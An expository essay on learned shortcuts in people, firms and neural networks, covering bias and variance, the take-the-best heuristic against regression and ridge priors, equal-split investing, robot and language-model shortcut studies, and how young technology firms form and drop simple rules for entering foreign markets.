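# Learned shortcuts in organizations and neural networks: bias, robustness and alignment

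## What a learned shortcut is, and what bias and robustness mean

A learned shortcut is a rule that a person, firm or machine picks up from experience and that works only while some incidental pattern in that experience holds. Psychologists who study decisions, management scholars who study how organizations learn, and computer scientists who train neural networks have all studied rules that ignore most of the available information. One school of decision research considers ignoring information a strength, while most work on neural networks treats it as a defect to remove.

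Bingham and Eisenhardt (2011), in *Rational Heuristics*, followed six young technology firms from Singapore, the United States and Finland as they entered foreign markets. One of the American firms, given the pseudonym U-Analytics, had settled on a rule to expand only into English-speaking markets. When a third party in Australia contacted the firm, its executives knew little about the country, but the rule covered it and they moved quickly. The rule mentioned only language, but the founder had grown up in the United Kingdom and knew the culture of the Commonwealth, so "English-speaking" stood in for much other useful information, including things the founder could not have listed in advance.

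The network's rule comes from a robot experiment in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, to place a cup on a left or a right target. In the demonstrations, the left target always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right target with a green cup and a bare table. One model, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every test that kept these pairings. When the researchers crossed them, for example by asking for the left target with the green cup, it failed every time, always reaching with the arm that matched the scenery in the demonstrations. A sister model, SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, still followed the instruction in 47.5% of the crossed trials, so the data alone did not determine which rule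 a model learned. These tests were small, with one trained model per condition and twenty trials per arrangement. Results were mixed in two simulated setups with three training runs each. Where the background color was the cue, SmolVLA-V1 again followed it in every crossed trial. Where the camera angle was the cue, it followed the cue in 45% of crossed trials and the instruction in 4%, but it also succeeded in only 37% of trials with the familiar pairings.

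### Simple rules, proxies and shortcuts

A *simple rule*, or *heuristic*, is a rule of thumb drawn from experience that uses only a few of the available facts. A *proxy* is a feature or goal that went together with the intended one during learning but differs from it. The firm used language as a proxy for familiarity, and the robot used the towel as a proxy for the instruction. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that works on the training data and on ordinary tests but fails when an incidental pattern in the data no longer holds. The robot's rule is plainly a shortcut, while the firm's may or may not be. Testing the firm's rule would require a case where language and familiarity don't go together, such as an English-speaking country whose business customs the founder did not know. Australia was not obviously such a case.

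The definition of a shortcut follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy problem in which a network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are at the top right or bottom left and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules give correct answers: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. These rules also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on such pictures doesn't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that the network should go by shape. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on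 the observer.

A proxy can be more abstract than a towel, as when a model uses grammar as a proxy for topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) gave the open OLMo-2 language models further training on 21,606 sentences in which each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The largest model they tested then completed 94% of facts correctly in the familiar pattern, and 93% when the researchers put in words of opposite meaning. It completed 40% correctly when the same facts came in a pattern from another subject area. In the paper's most striking example, a model answers "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this is an extreme case. The same model was right only 13% of the time on scrambled sentences of that sort.

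Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes both the test-based view and a causal view, in which a shortcut is any feature whose correlation with the answer is not causal and so becomes unreliable once the process behind the data changes. The purple cup was a shortcut from the first demonstration under the causal view, but under the test-based view it became visible as one only when somebody crossed the cues. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proposes a definition based on information, in which the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none in deployment. Taken literally, this definition excludes the robot example, because the instruction already determined which side was correct and the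 cup's color added no information.

Gerigk and colleagues give a definition that does fit. Let $T$ be the task in the instruction, $U$ the visual information the robot needs, $Z$ an irrelevant visual cue and $A$ the action. The intended policy chooses $A$ from $U$ and $T$, while the shortcut policy uses $U$ and $Z$. During training $T$ and $Z$ are statistically dependent, and when they match perfectly the two policies act alike. The policies act differently only on the crossed pairs.

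### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, its weights. To train one on examples, developers collect inputs $x_i$ with the right answers $y_i$, run the inputs through the network, and measure how far its outputs $f(x_i; w)$ lie from those answers. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, used the mean squared error over the $N$ training examples,

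$$E(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f(x_i; w)\big)^2,$$

and then moved all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, again and again: $w_{t+1} = w_t - \epsilon \nabla E(w_t)$. Current networks are vastly larger and often use other measures of error, but the loop is the same. Afterwards the developers check the network on a test set, examples they held back from training. Usually they split one pool of data at random, so the test examples share whatever incidental patterns the training examples have.

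Training error depends only on the network's outputs, so two rules that give the same outputs on every training example have the same error. No step of training favors a rule because it is the one people intended. Which rule the network learns depends on the design of the network and its training, partly through *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions when several fit the data.

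Reinforcement learning supplies no right answers. The system acts, in a game or a simulated world or a piece of software, and receives a number, the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It strengthens any route to the reward, including routes the designers never thought of. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that experimenters rewarded for telling apart the colors in a maze, a surprising feat given how poor a rat's color vision is. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odor, the ability disappeared. (The source is a researcher's recollection in a personal communication, so the story illustrates the point without proving much.)

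### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a learner sees a sample of data $D$ and forms an estimate $f(D)$ of some true value $\mu$. A different sample would have produced a different estimate. Write $\bar f$ for the average estimate over all the samples the learner might have seen. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(D)-\mu)^2\big] = (\bar f - \mu)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(D)-\bar f)^2\big].$$

To derive it, split $f(D)-\mu$ into $(f(D)-\bar f) + (\bar f-\mu)$, square, and take the average; the cross term vanishes because $f(D)-\bar f$ averages zero. The first term on the right is the square of the *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over all samples. The second is the *variance*, how much the learner's conclusions change from one sample of experience to another. If the task is to predict the next observation, and not $\mu$ itself, the randomness of that observation adds a term that no learner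 can remove:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer show the trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. A curve with 13 parameters follows the recorded year more closely than one with four. But when they fitted curves to random samples of days and predicted the remaining days, a curve with five parameters did best. The more flexible curves had fitted chance fluctuations, which differ from sample to sample. They repeated the exercise with an invented climate whose true curve they knew, so that they could compute bias and variance separately. Curves too simple for the true pattern were biased, while those more complex than the true pattern had no bias but had variance that grew with their complexity.

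A bigger network does not always have more variance. In 1992, Geman and colleagues expected variance to grow with network size, and largely found that it did. But *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) describes 2019 measurements on modern designs in which variance fell as already very large networks grew wider. The decomposition of error into bias and variance is algebra and still holds, but we can't infer a network's variance from its number of parameters, as textbooks often do. A large parameter count therefore doesn't show that a network needs crude rules to keep its variance down.

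"Bias" has two other common meanings in the literature on shortcuts. One is prejudice. Geirhos and colleagues mention a résumé-screening network whose decisions favored men. A network that exactly reproduced a prejudiced employer's past decisions would have no statistical bias as a predictor of them, but its decisions would be just as prejudiced. The other meaning is *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into a learner, such as the layout of a network. An inductive bias reduces variance, and it adds statistical bias only where the assumption is wrong. It can also block a shortcut. The network that sorted stars from moons by location had every input connected to every unit in the next layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned that rule. Geman and colleagues thought that finding the "right" biases was a harder and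 more basic problem than learning itself. Below, "bias" on its own means statistical bias.

### Two learners and a value that moves

Suppose the true value is 1. Learner A takes $n$ observations, each scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 2, and answers with their average. A has no bias, and its variance is $2^2/n$, so its expected squared error is $4/n$. Learner B ignores the observations and always answers 0.5. B has no variance and a bias of $-0.5$, so its squared error is always 0.25.

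B does better when $4/n$ exceeds 0.25, that is, when $n$ is below 16. With 4 observations, A's expected error is 1, four times B's. They tie at 16, and at 100 A's error is 0.04. So a learner with little experience can do better by giving a slightly wrong answer every time than by relying on its few observations. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, cites a real rule like B, used by managers who write off any customer who has bought nothing for nine months. New samples don't change that cut-off.

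Now let A learn from four observations while the true value is 1, and let the value move afterwards, before anyone tests the answers.

| True value at the test | A's expected squared error | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6.25 |

In A's column, the first number is the squared distance between the old value and the new one, and the second is the variance from the small sample. B's lead grows if the value falls to 0, but A does better if it rises to 3. For a new value $\theta$, A's error is $4/n + (\theta-1)^2$ and B's is $(\theta-0.5)^2$, so A does better exactly when $\theta > 0.75 + 4/n$. With four observations, this threshold is 1.75. With unlimited data, it is 0.75, halfway between the two learners' answers, so which learner does better depends only on whose answer is closer to the new value.

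*Robustness to noise* means giving nearly the same answer whichever sample of experience the learner gets. B is perfectly robust in this sense, because it has zero variance in every row of the table. *Robustness to changed conditions* means continuing to work when the world differs from the one that supplied the experience. B is robust in this sense when the value falls to 0 but not when it rises to 3. Its variance is zero in both cases, so predicting whether B will keep working requires knowing something about where its fixed answer came from and how the world is likely to change.

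The example also understates how well A can do, because it doesn't update A after the value changes. If A uses four new observations taken after the move to 3 and discards the old ones, its expected error drops back to 1. B's expected error remains 6.25 while the value stays at 3.

### The claim, and what to ask of a rule

In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that a rule of thumb can sometimes predict better than a method that uses more information, even when the extra information is free. This contradicts the common view that people use such rules only to save effort, at some loss of accuracy. Their main example is take-the-best, which decides by the first cue that separates two options. More generally, they claim that "a biased mind can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly" than an unbiased one that relies on heavier, general-purpose processing. Bingham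 and Eisenhardt apply this argument to firms. In its broadest form, the argument is that using a shortcut means accepting bias in return for robustness.

The decomposition supports this for robustness to noise. Gigerenzer states the formula for what he calls a minimal form of uncertainty, with a stable population and random samples, and under those conditions learner B's advantage can be proved. People often hope simple rules will also be robust when the population changes. In slides for an invited talk, Gigerenzer asks researchers to test "out-of-population prediction, not just out-of-sample", and expects simple models to do well in uncertain, dynamic situations. That may be true of many simple rules, but it does not follow from low variance, as the move to 3 shows, and it needs evidence about particular rules in particular environments. Brighton and Gigerenzer themselves call ignoring information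 a bet that can fail, even in an environment where the rule has no bias.

The robot fits the claim badly for another reason. While cup, towel and instruction went together, the rule "follow the scenery" gave the correct action every time, so there was no visible bias to trade for some other benefit. The error appeared only on the crossed trials, and then all at once. With a shortcut of this kind, both components of error look low until conditions change, and an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem because it is drawn from the same pool as the training data.

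Whether the claim holds for a given rule therefore depends on five things.

- *What experience produced it?* Four observations and four million call for different amounts of caution, and a million examples with the same towel in the background are in one respect a single example.
- *What does it ignore?* A learner can have information and not use it. Gerigk and colleagues retrained their robot models with a method that makes the visual cues an unstable guide to the task. In simulation, retrained models still carried the cue inside the network, where a simple probe could read it off, but most of them had largely stopped acting on it.
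- *What does it stand in for?* The U-Analytics rule is only as good as the link between a country's language and what the founder knew about it.
- *What happens when conditions change?* The answer has to come from a case that separates the proxy from the real thing. More cases of the old kind do not help.
- *Can the learner notice, and drop it?* The executives at U-Analytics could state their rule in words, and so could argue about it after a bad result. SmolVLA-V1 had no such means. People had to suspect the towel, cross the cues and retrain the model, after which it followed the instruction in all the crossed trials.

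## One-reason rules that beat regression

Take-the-best is a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. The user checks the known facts one at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides by the first one that differs between the cities. Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced the rule in 1996, expecting it to be slightly less accurate than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many facts at once. It was at least as accurate on German cities, and researchers have argued about why ever since.

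### How take-the-best decides

The facts are yes-or-no *cues*, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. A cue separates two cities if the answer is yes for one and no for the other. Its *validity* is the share of separated pairs in which the "yes" city really is the larger:

$$v_i = \frac{\text{correct inferences using cue } i}{\text{possible inferences using cue } i}.$$

Among German cities with more than 100,000 people, the football cue has a validity of 0.87. Take-the-best then consists of three rules:

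- *Search rule:* go through the cues in order of validity, highest first.
- *Stopping rule:* stop at the first cue that separates the two cities.
- *Decision rule:* choose the city with the "yes".

If no cue separates the two cities, the person guesses. The original version starts with another step, in which a person who has heard of only one of the cities picks that one.

| Cue | Validity | Share of pairs it separates | Hamburg | Cologne | Essen | Dortmund |
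|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 2% | no | no | no | no |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 25% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | 30% | yes | yes | no | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 38% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | 30% | yes | no | no | no |
| One-letter license plate | 0.75 | 34% | no | yes | yes | no |
| University | 0.71 | 51% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
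| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 30% | no | no | yes | yes |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 27% | no | no | no | no |

Hamburg and Cologne tie on the first four cues. Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne isn't, so the search stops there and the answer is Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg had 1.65 million inhabitants and Cologne 0.95 million. The license plate cue, which favors Cologne, is never checked. *Tallying*, a rival rule that gives every cue equal weight, counts five in favor of each city and produces a tie.

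Take-the-best uses the football cue to pick Dortmund as larger than Essen, but Essen had about 28,000 more people. The license plate cue would have favored Essen, but later cues cannot change a choice based on an earlier one, however many of them agree.

Take-the-best takes little work to apply but more to learn, because someone has to work out how often each cue was right before ranking the cues. It judges each cue separately, ignoring how the cues relate to one another. For example, the biggest former exposition sites all lie on the Intercity line, so the two cues partly repeat the same information. Regression, by contrast, adjusts its weights for such overlaps.

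### Twenty data sets

The result from one set of cities could be a fluke, but Gigerenzer and Brighton also describe a larger contest, which Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999 on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Ten of the sets came from a textbook on regression. Each task compared two things, such as predicting which of two Chicago high schools would have the higher dropout rate. The researchers cross-validated each method by fitting it to one part of the data and scoring it on the rest.

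Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases take-the-best was the most accurate, followed by tallying and then regression. All the averages lay between about 68% and 78% correct, so the gaps were only a few percentage points. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues on average, against 7.7 for each of the others. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists consistently predicted that take-the-best would score 5 to 10 points below regression.

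Work by Robyn Dawes and others in the 1970s had already shown that tallying could beat regression, but those comparisons were slightly unfair to regression because it had to predict new cases and tallying did not. The 1999 contest removed that imbalance.

Gigerenzer and Brighton call a rule *ecologically rational* when it suits the structure of the environment where it is used. They consider the main question to be which environments suit which rules, since averages over 20 data sets don't show which rule to use on a new one. Einhorn and Hogarth gave an early answer for tallying in 1975. It did well when the cues together explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, there were ten or fewer objects per cue, and the cues overlapped. Under those conditions, regression has to estimate many weights from little evidence.

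### Neural networks and decision trees

Regression is also fairly easy to beat, because it assumes that the cues simply add up. In *Fast, Frugal and Rational*, Chater and colleagues (2003) compared take-the-best with four more flexible methods on the German cities. One was a neural network with nine inputs, two hidden units and one output. Two were exemplar models, which judge a new pair by its resemblance to stored pairs. The fourth, C4.5, builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the cues. They trained every method on a portion of the 6,806 possible comparisons (each pair of cities in both orders) and scored it on all 6,806.

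Take-the-best matched or beat its rivals when up to about 40% of the data was used for training. Above that, the methods that used more information did slightly better. Chater and colleagues were impressed by the rule, but they noted that all the scores were close and concluded that guessing city sizes is a poor way to compare such methods.

Henry Brighton objected that the 6,806 test comparisons included the ones used in training, so the scoring rewarded memorization. A lookup table that memorized 80% of the comparisons and guessed the rest would score 90% on this test but 50% on comparisons it had never seen. When Brighton reran the contest in 2006 with cross-validation, take-the-best beat every rival at every sample size, and further analysis of the 20 data sets showed that this was the usual result. Brighton and Gigerenzer later published the curves for house prices, the biodiversity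 of Galápagos islands and the lifespans of mammals, where take-the-best again led at most sample sizes.

Brighton was right about the scoring, and the reanalysis is the better test, but its evidence on neural networks is limited. The network in Gigerenzer and Brighton's published curves has no hidden layer and amounts to logistic regression, so it is simpler than the one Chater and colleagues trained. Both networks are tiny by current standards, so neither comparison is much of a guide to large modern networks.

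The reanalysis also included a version of take-the-best that takes the relations between cues into account. The ordinary rule computes each cue's validity over all the pairs that the cue separates. The modified version picks the best cue, sets aside the pairs that cue decides, recomputes the validity of the remaining cues on the leftover pairs, and repeats. On the city task, this change lowered the rule's performance to that of the decision trees and the other rivals. So the advantage of take-the-best probably came more from ignoring the relations between cues than from looking at few cues.

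### Two artificial worlds

To find out why, Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which, as with the invented climate, they knew the truth.

In the *binary* environment, an object's value is its row of cues read as a binary number. With three cues there are eight objects, and 011 is worth 3 and 100 is worth 4. The cues are uncorrelated, and each outweighs all the later ones together (4 is more than 2 + 1), so take-the-best and a correctly weighted linear model always give the same answer. The rule should therefore do well there. In the *Guttman* environment, the cues overlap as much as possible. With five cues there are five objects, from 00001, worth 0, through 00011, worth 1, up to 11111, worth 4. Every cue has a validity of 1. The actual test used 64 objects with six cues in the binary environment and 32 objects with 32 cues in the Guttman one.

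Take-the-best performed worse than its elaborate version in the binary environment and better in the Guttman environment. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both.

Arithmetic on the three-cue binary case suggests a reason. Over all pairs, the second cue has a validity of 0.75 and the third 0.625, close enough that a small sample can easily reverse their order. Among pairs that tie on the first cue, the validities are 1 and 0.75. This gap is wider, so the elaborate version should get the order right more often. In the Guttman environment, every cue that separates two objects points to the larger one, so any order works. The extra computation cannot improve the order there, and it has to rely on ever smaller sets of leftover pairs.

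This counts against the slogan that biased minds make better inferences. Take-the-best had zero bias both in the environment where it won and in the one where it lost, so bias can't explain its win. Gigerenzer and Brighton more or less grant this when they write that the rule is a bet on lower variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer still use the word "biased", because they consider a specialized method biased by virtue of being specialized. But that is inductive bias, which need not involve statistical bias. It would be more accurate to say that a learner that considers fewer possibilities can infer better from small samples, if the possibilities it leaves out don't matter much or would have been hard to estimate.

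Some methods do accept bias to reduce variance. Ridge regression, for example, shrinks the weights in a regression toward zero and often predicts better than regression without the shrinkage. But this trade-off did not occur in these two environments.

### Splitting money equally

The same issue arises in investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide an investment among assets for the best balance of return and risk. For his own retirement savings, he split the money equally among the funds on offer. This equal-split rule, or 1/*N*, uses no past data, so it has no estimation variance.

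DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared the equal split with 14 optimizing methods on seven investment problems. Every month, each optimizing method used the previous ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the next month. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that the equal split ranked first of the 15 on certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio's risky one), second on turnover (how much trading a strategy requires) and fifth on the Sharpe ratio (the return earned per unit of risk). No optimizing method consistently did better.

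The optimizers struggle because they have to estimate so many quantities. With 25 assets, Markowitz's method needs 25 expected returns and 325 variances and covariances, but ten years of data provide only 120 monthly observations of each asset. With enough data the method must eventually win. For portfolios resembling the US stock market, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal estimated that this would take around 3,000 months (250 years) of data with 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. The economy would change so much over such a period that in practice the optimizer may never catch up.

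The investment test also comes closest to a test under changed conditions, because it ran forward in time through whatever changes the markets went through. The city, school and house contests drew their training and test cases from one pool, so they measure robustness to noise. The equal split did well in the investment test, but partly because someone had already chosen a sensible list of assets to split the money among.

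### The rules as extreme priors

The most serious objection is only to the explanation of these results. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), argue that ignoring information is never the best policy. In their account, tallying and take-the-best do well because they are crude versions of a better learner, one that uses all the information but doesn't rely on it too heavily.

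They start from ridge regression. For $n$ comparisons, let $X$ hold the cue differences and $y$ the outcomes. Ridge regression chooses the weights

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \big\{\lVert y - Xw\rVert^2 + \theta \lVert w\rVert^2\big\}.$$

The second term penalizes large weights. In Bayesian terms, it expresses a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any data, that each weight is probably near zero, with a typical size of $\eta$. Here $\theta = \sigma^2/\eta^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. A smaller $\eta$ means a stronger prior.

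Now suppose the learner already knows each cue's direction, for instance that having a football team never counts against a city's size. Given the data, the plausibility of a set of weights with the right signs is proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{2\eta^2}\Big).$$

Rescale the weights by writing $u = w/\eta$. The expression becomes

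$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert y-\eta Xu\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2}{2}\Big).$$

As $\eta$ shrinks to zero, the first factor stops depending on $u$, so the data no longer affect the result. Only the prior is left, under which every rescaled weight has the same average size, $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. Rescaling all the weights together never changes which of two options wins, so with an infinitely strong prior the model is equivalent to tallying, which gives every cue equal weight. With a very weak prior, it becomes ordinary regression with the signs fixed.

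Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that suppresses the relations between cues and leaves the cues themselves alone. At full strength, each cue gets the weight it would have in a regression with no other cue in it. If the cue was right $R$ times and wrong $W$ times, that weight is

$$\frac{R-W}{R+W} = 2v-1,$$

or 0.74 for the football cue. Deciding by the single largest weight among the cues that separate the two options is then exactly take-the-best. Letting each cue cast one vote gives a version of tallying that learns the directions from data. With the prior switched off, both decision rules give the same choices as ordinary regression.

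Regression and the simple rules are therefore the two ends of one scale, and Parpart and colleagues could test everything in between. They used the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. They trained the model that knows the cue directions on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. Its best setting lay between the two ends in all 20 data sets, whatever the size of the training sample. The best setting for the model that leads to take-the-best also lay between the ends in all 20.

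They also found that regression beat tallying when both methods were given the directions of the cues in advance. Much of regression's trouble with small samples may therefore come from getting the sign of a cue wrong, for example by estimating that having a football team predicts a smaller city. Avoiding that mistake takes only ordinary background knowledge and has little to do with the benefits of ignoring information.

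Which method predicts better also depends on sample size. Parpart and colleagues found that, on house prices, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost after 100. They drew the training comparisons from the 231 possible among 22 houses, so most of the houses in the test had already appeared in training, which may have helped the more flexible method. Brighton's complaint about Chater's test also applies here, though less strongly.

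Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strength by comparing how each setting performed on the test cases. A learner with ten comparisons can't see the test cases, so it must either know the right strength beforehand or use some of its scarce data to find it. The paper's Bayesian guarantee that more information always helps also assumes that the learner's model of the world is correctly specified.

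The heuristics school had published an answer of this kind before the objection appeared. Brighton and Gigerenzer argue that organisations often face problems whose true structure is unknown or unknowable, and that anyone who optimizes in that position is knowingly optimizing the wrong thing. They also consider ridge regression related to their own rules, since it too allows a wrong model in order to reduce variance. On this view, what matters is which simplifications work on which problems, so it is not a problem for the school if a half-strength prior beats take-the-best on some data set.

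That is a reasonable defense of studying simple rules, but making it means giving up the stronger claim that a mind would gain nothing from a more complex strategy even if thinking took no effort. Finding a peak in all twenty cases counts against that claim, whether or not anyone's model was correctly specified. So does Persson and Juslin's simulation of the city task, which Chater and colleagues mention in a footnote. In it, ridge regression beat take-the-best when data were scarce, which is when the rule should do best. The narrower claim that remains is still useful. With little data, a crude rule can beat a flexible method that fits the data too closely, and using the rule requires no decision about how closely to fit them.

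More data do not make these rules less crude. Take-the-best can reorder its cues as evidence comes in, but it never learns how they overlap. Tallying with fixed directions and the equal split do not change at all, because neither estimates anything from data.

### Whether people use them

None of this settles how people decide. Parpart and colleagues suggest that simple rules may describe human choices well only because they resemble a subtler strategy in the middle of the scale. Chater and colleagues add that people combine many cues quickly and effortlessly when listening to speech or moving their limbs, so looking at one cue at a time need not be easier for a brain. They also review experiments by Bröder in which 28% of participants in one study and 53% in another decided roughly in line with take-the-best. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite later work by Bergert and Nosofsky in which most participants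 did.

Researchers also disagree about where people get such rules. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) offers a computational model of how people might discover them. Even people who already have the rule need a good deal of experience to learn the order of the cues. Newell and Shanks gave 16 participants 60 practice trials with four cues, whose validities were 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.69, and only three participants then looked up the cues in that order. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that 60 trials were far too few. The third cue is right only about one more time per hundred trials than the fourth, so even someone with a perfect memory would have needed at least 100 trials to tell them apart.

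## Young technology firms entering foreign markets

A firm that expands abroad gets far less practice than the participants in Newell and Shanks's experiment. It may enter five or six countries, each different from the last, and it never finds out what would have happened in the ones it skipped. Bingham and Eisenhardt studied what firms learn from so little experience. Most earlier studies had inferred learning from results, such as costs that fell as output grew, without identifying what the firms had learned.

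The researchers studied six firms, two each from Singapore, the United States and Finland, and gave each a pseudonym starting with its home country's initial, such as U-Analytics. They held about 50 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with top executives and country managers. They asked each person to describe a market entry step by step before asking what the firm had learned. They counted a lesson only when two or more people described it independently, and they checked later entries to see whether the firm had used it.

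### Four kinds of rule

The firms had learned short rules that left most of the details open, whereas Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of postal shops, had 330 separate steps for entering a country. Bingham and Eisenhardt sorted the firms' rules into four kinds.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Which countries, customers or products to pursue | S-Security: stay within Asia |
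| Procedural | How to carry out an entry | F-Supplysoft: buy a local company |
| Temporal | The order, pace or rhythm of entries | S-Enterprise: the United States, then Japan, then the rest of Asia |
| Priority | Which acceptable opportunities come first | S-Enterprise: prefer Asian countries that promote the Rosetta Net business standard |

All six firms formed selection and procedural rules during their first entry, and began to form temporal and priority rules only later. S-Security, for example, sold security software in Singapore by describing its features to IT managers. This approach brought few sales in Hong Kong, its first foreign market. New financial guidelines had led many companies there to make audit responsible for information security instead of IT, and customers wanted solutions fitted to their needs. The firm learned a selection rule (sell to the audit group) and a procedural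 rule (sell by consulting), and used both in Malaysia a year later.

S-Enterprise formed its priority rule only after entering several countries. Its executives had seen activity around Rosetta Net in Singapore and Taiwan but did not grasp its importance. They then sold in the United States and Japan, where the standard was promoted less, and saw from the contrast how much it had helped. Bingham and Eisenhardt add that relating several entries to one another takes more expertise, as when a chess master keeps many moves in mind. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the order in which the rules appeared, since a firm that has entered only one country has little to rank.

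### Two rules from start to finish

U-Analytics entered Australia and then the United Kingdom under its rule of expanding only into English-speaking markets. The company probably had this rule before it entered any foreign market, since Australia was its first entry and a vice president recalled that the executives had "already decided" on English-speaking markets when the opportunity came up. The founder's British upbringing is a more likely source of the rule than experience abroad.

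The first two entries didn't test the rule either, since both countries were English-speaking and culturally familiar. The executives dropped the rule when they saw that it was keeping them out of attractive markets, and went on to enter France, Germany and Korea. They could have kept a preference for English-speaking countries or widened the rule to include large markets, but did neither. No failure in an English-speaking country prompted the change. People following a rule often can't see the opportunities it excludes, but these executives could.

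F-Supplysoft, a Finnish firm whose software helps retailers manage their stock, gradually developed a rule for entering foreign markets and later abandoned it. The firm entered Sweden by buying a company there, which went well, so its executives concluded that they should enter new countries through acquisitions. While entering Norway, they decided that the support of the Swedish company's managers had contributed greatly to that success, so they added a rule to win over a target's executives before buying. After problems with the company they bought in France, they came to think that managers also needed attention after the sale. By the time the firm entered Germany, the rule included investing heavily in integrating the new company.

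The executives later concluded that acquisitions were often too expensive and too slow, and they deleted all of these rules. In the United Kingdom, where they needed to establish a presence quickly to serve large potential customers, they rented a small serviced office. In the United States, they found good companies to buy, but the prices were "sky high", so they worked with partners instead.

### Why the firms deleted rules

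All six firms added rules and later cut some of them, a pattern that Bingham and Eisenhardt call *simplification cycling*. Firms dropped some rules that had served their purpose. S-Enterprise, for instance, had needed American customers first to impress Japanese buyers, but no longer needed that sequence once it had customers in Japan. In other cases, a broader rule replaced a narrow one. S-Security went from selling to "governments, insurance companies, and banks" to selling to any organization with a lot of proprietary data and the ability to pay, which led it to oil companies in Saudi Arabia and manufacturers in China. The new rule is less of a proxy because it is based on what the old customers had in common.

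Bingham and Eisenhardt use overfitting to explain why F-Supplysoft didn't keep its acquisition rule and add exceptions. Overfitting also made the 13-parameter curve a poor guide to London's temperatures. If the firm had based its method of entry on three yes-or-no facts (whether local companies were cheap, whether customers were in a hurry, and whether local managers would stay), it would have had to distinguish eight kinds of country. It had entered only four countries under the rule, so at least four kinds would have had no example. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The Power of Simpler Strategy*, Bingham compares executives to parents who draw too many lessons from their first child and find out with the second which ones carry over.

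Bingham and Eisenhardt also argue that the rules in a long list can conflict, and that a short list is easier to remember and revise. They support the second point with research on "neural plasticity", though they did not measure plasticity in the executives they studied.

The comparison with overfitting covers only part of what the firms did. Declining to add exceptions does resemble choosing a curve with fewer parameters. But when F-Supplysoft deleted its acquisition rule, it went back to judging each country on its circumstances, which takes more information than following the rule did. The firm no longer applied the rule where it didn't fit, but its decisions could now vary with what executives happened to notice about a country. Bingham and Eisenhardt acknowledge that a firm with too few rules makes poor use of its experience and may repeat old mistakes.

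### Simple rules in a simulated market

How much a firm should leave open depends on its market, and six cases are too few to work out how. Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009) instead used a computer simulation in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*. Each simulated business opportunity has ten features, each set to 1 or 0. A rule has ten positions, some fixed at 1 or 0 and the rest left open. For each open position, the firm improvises by picking 1 or 0 at random. It captures the opportunity and earns its payoff if enough of its ten actions match the opportunity's features.

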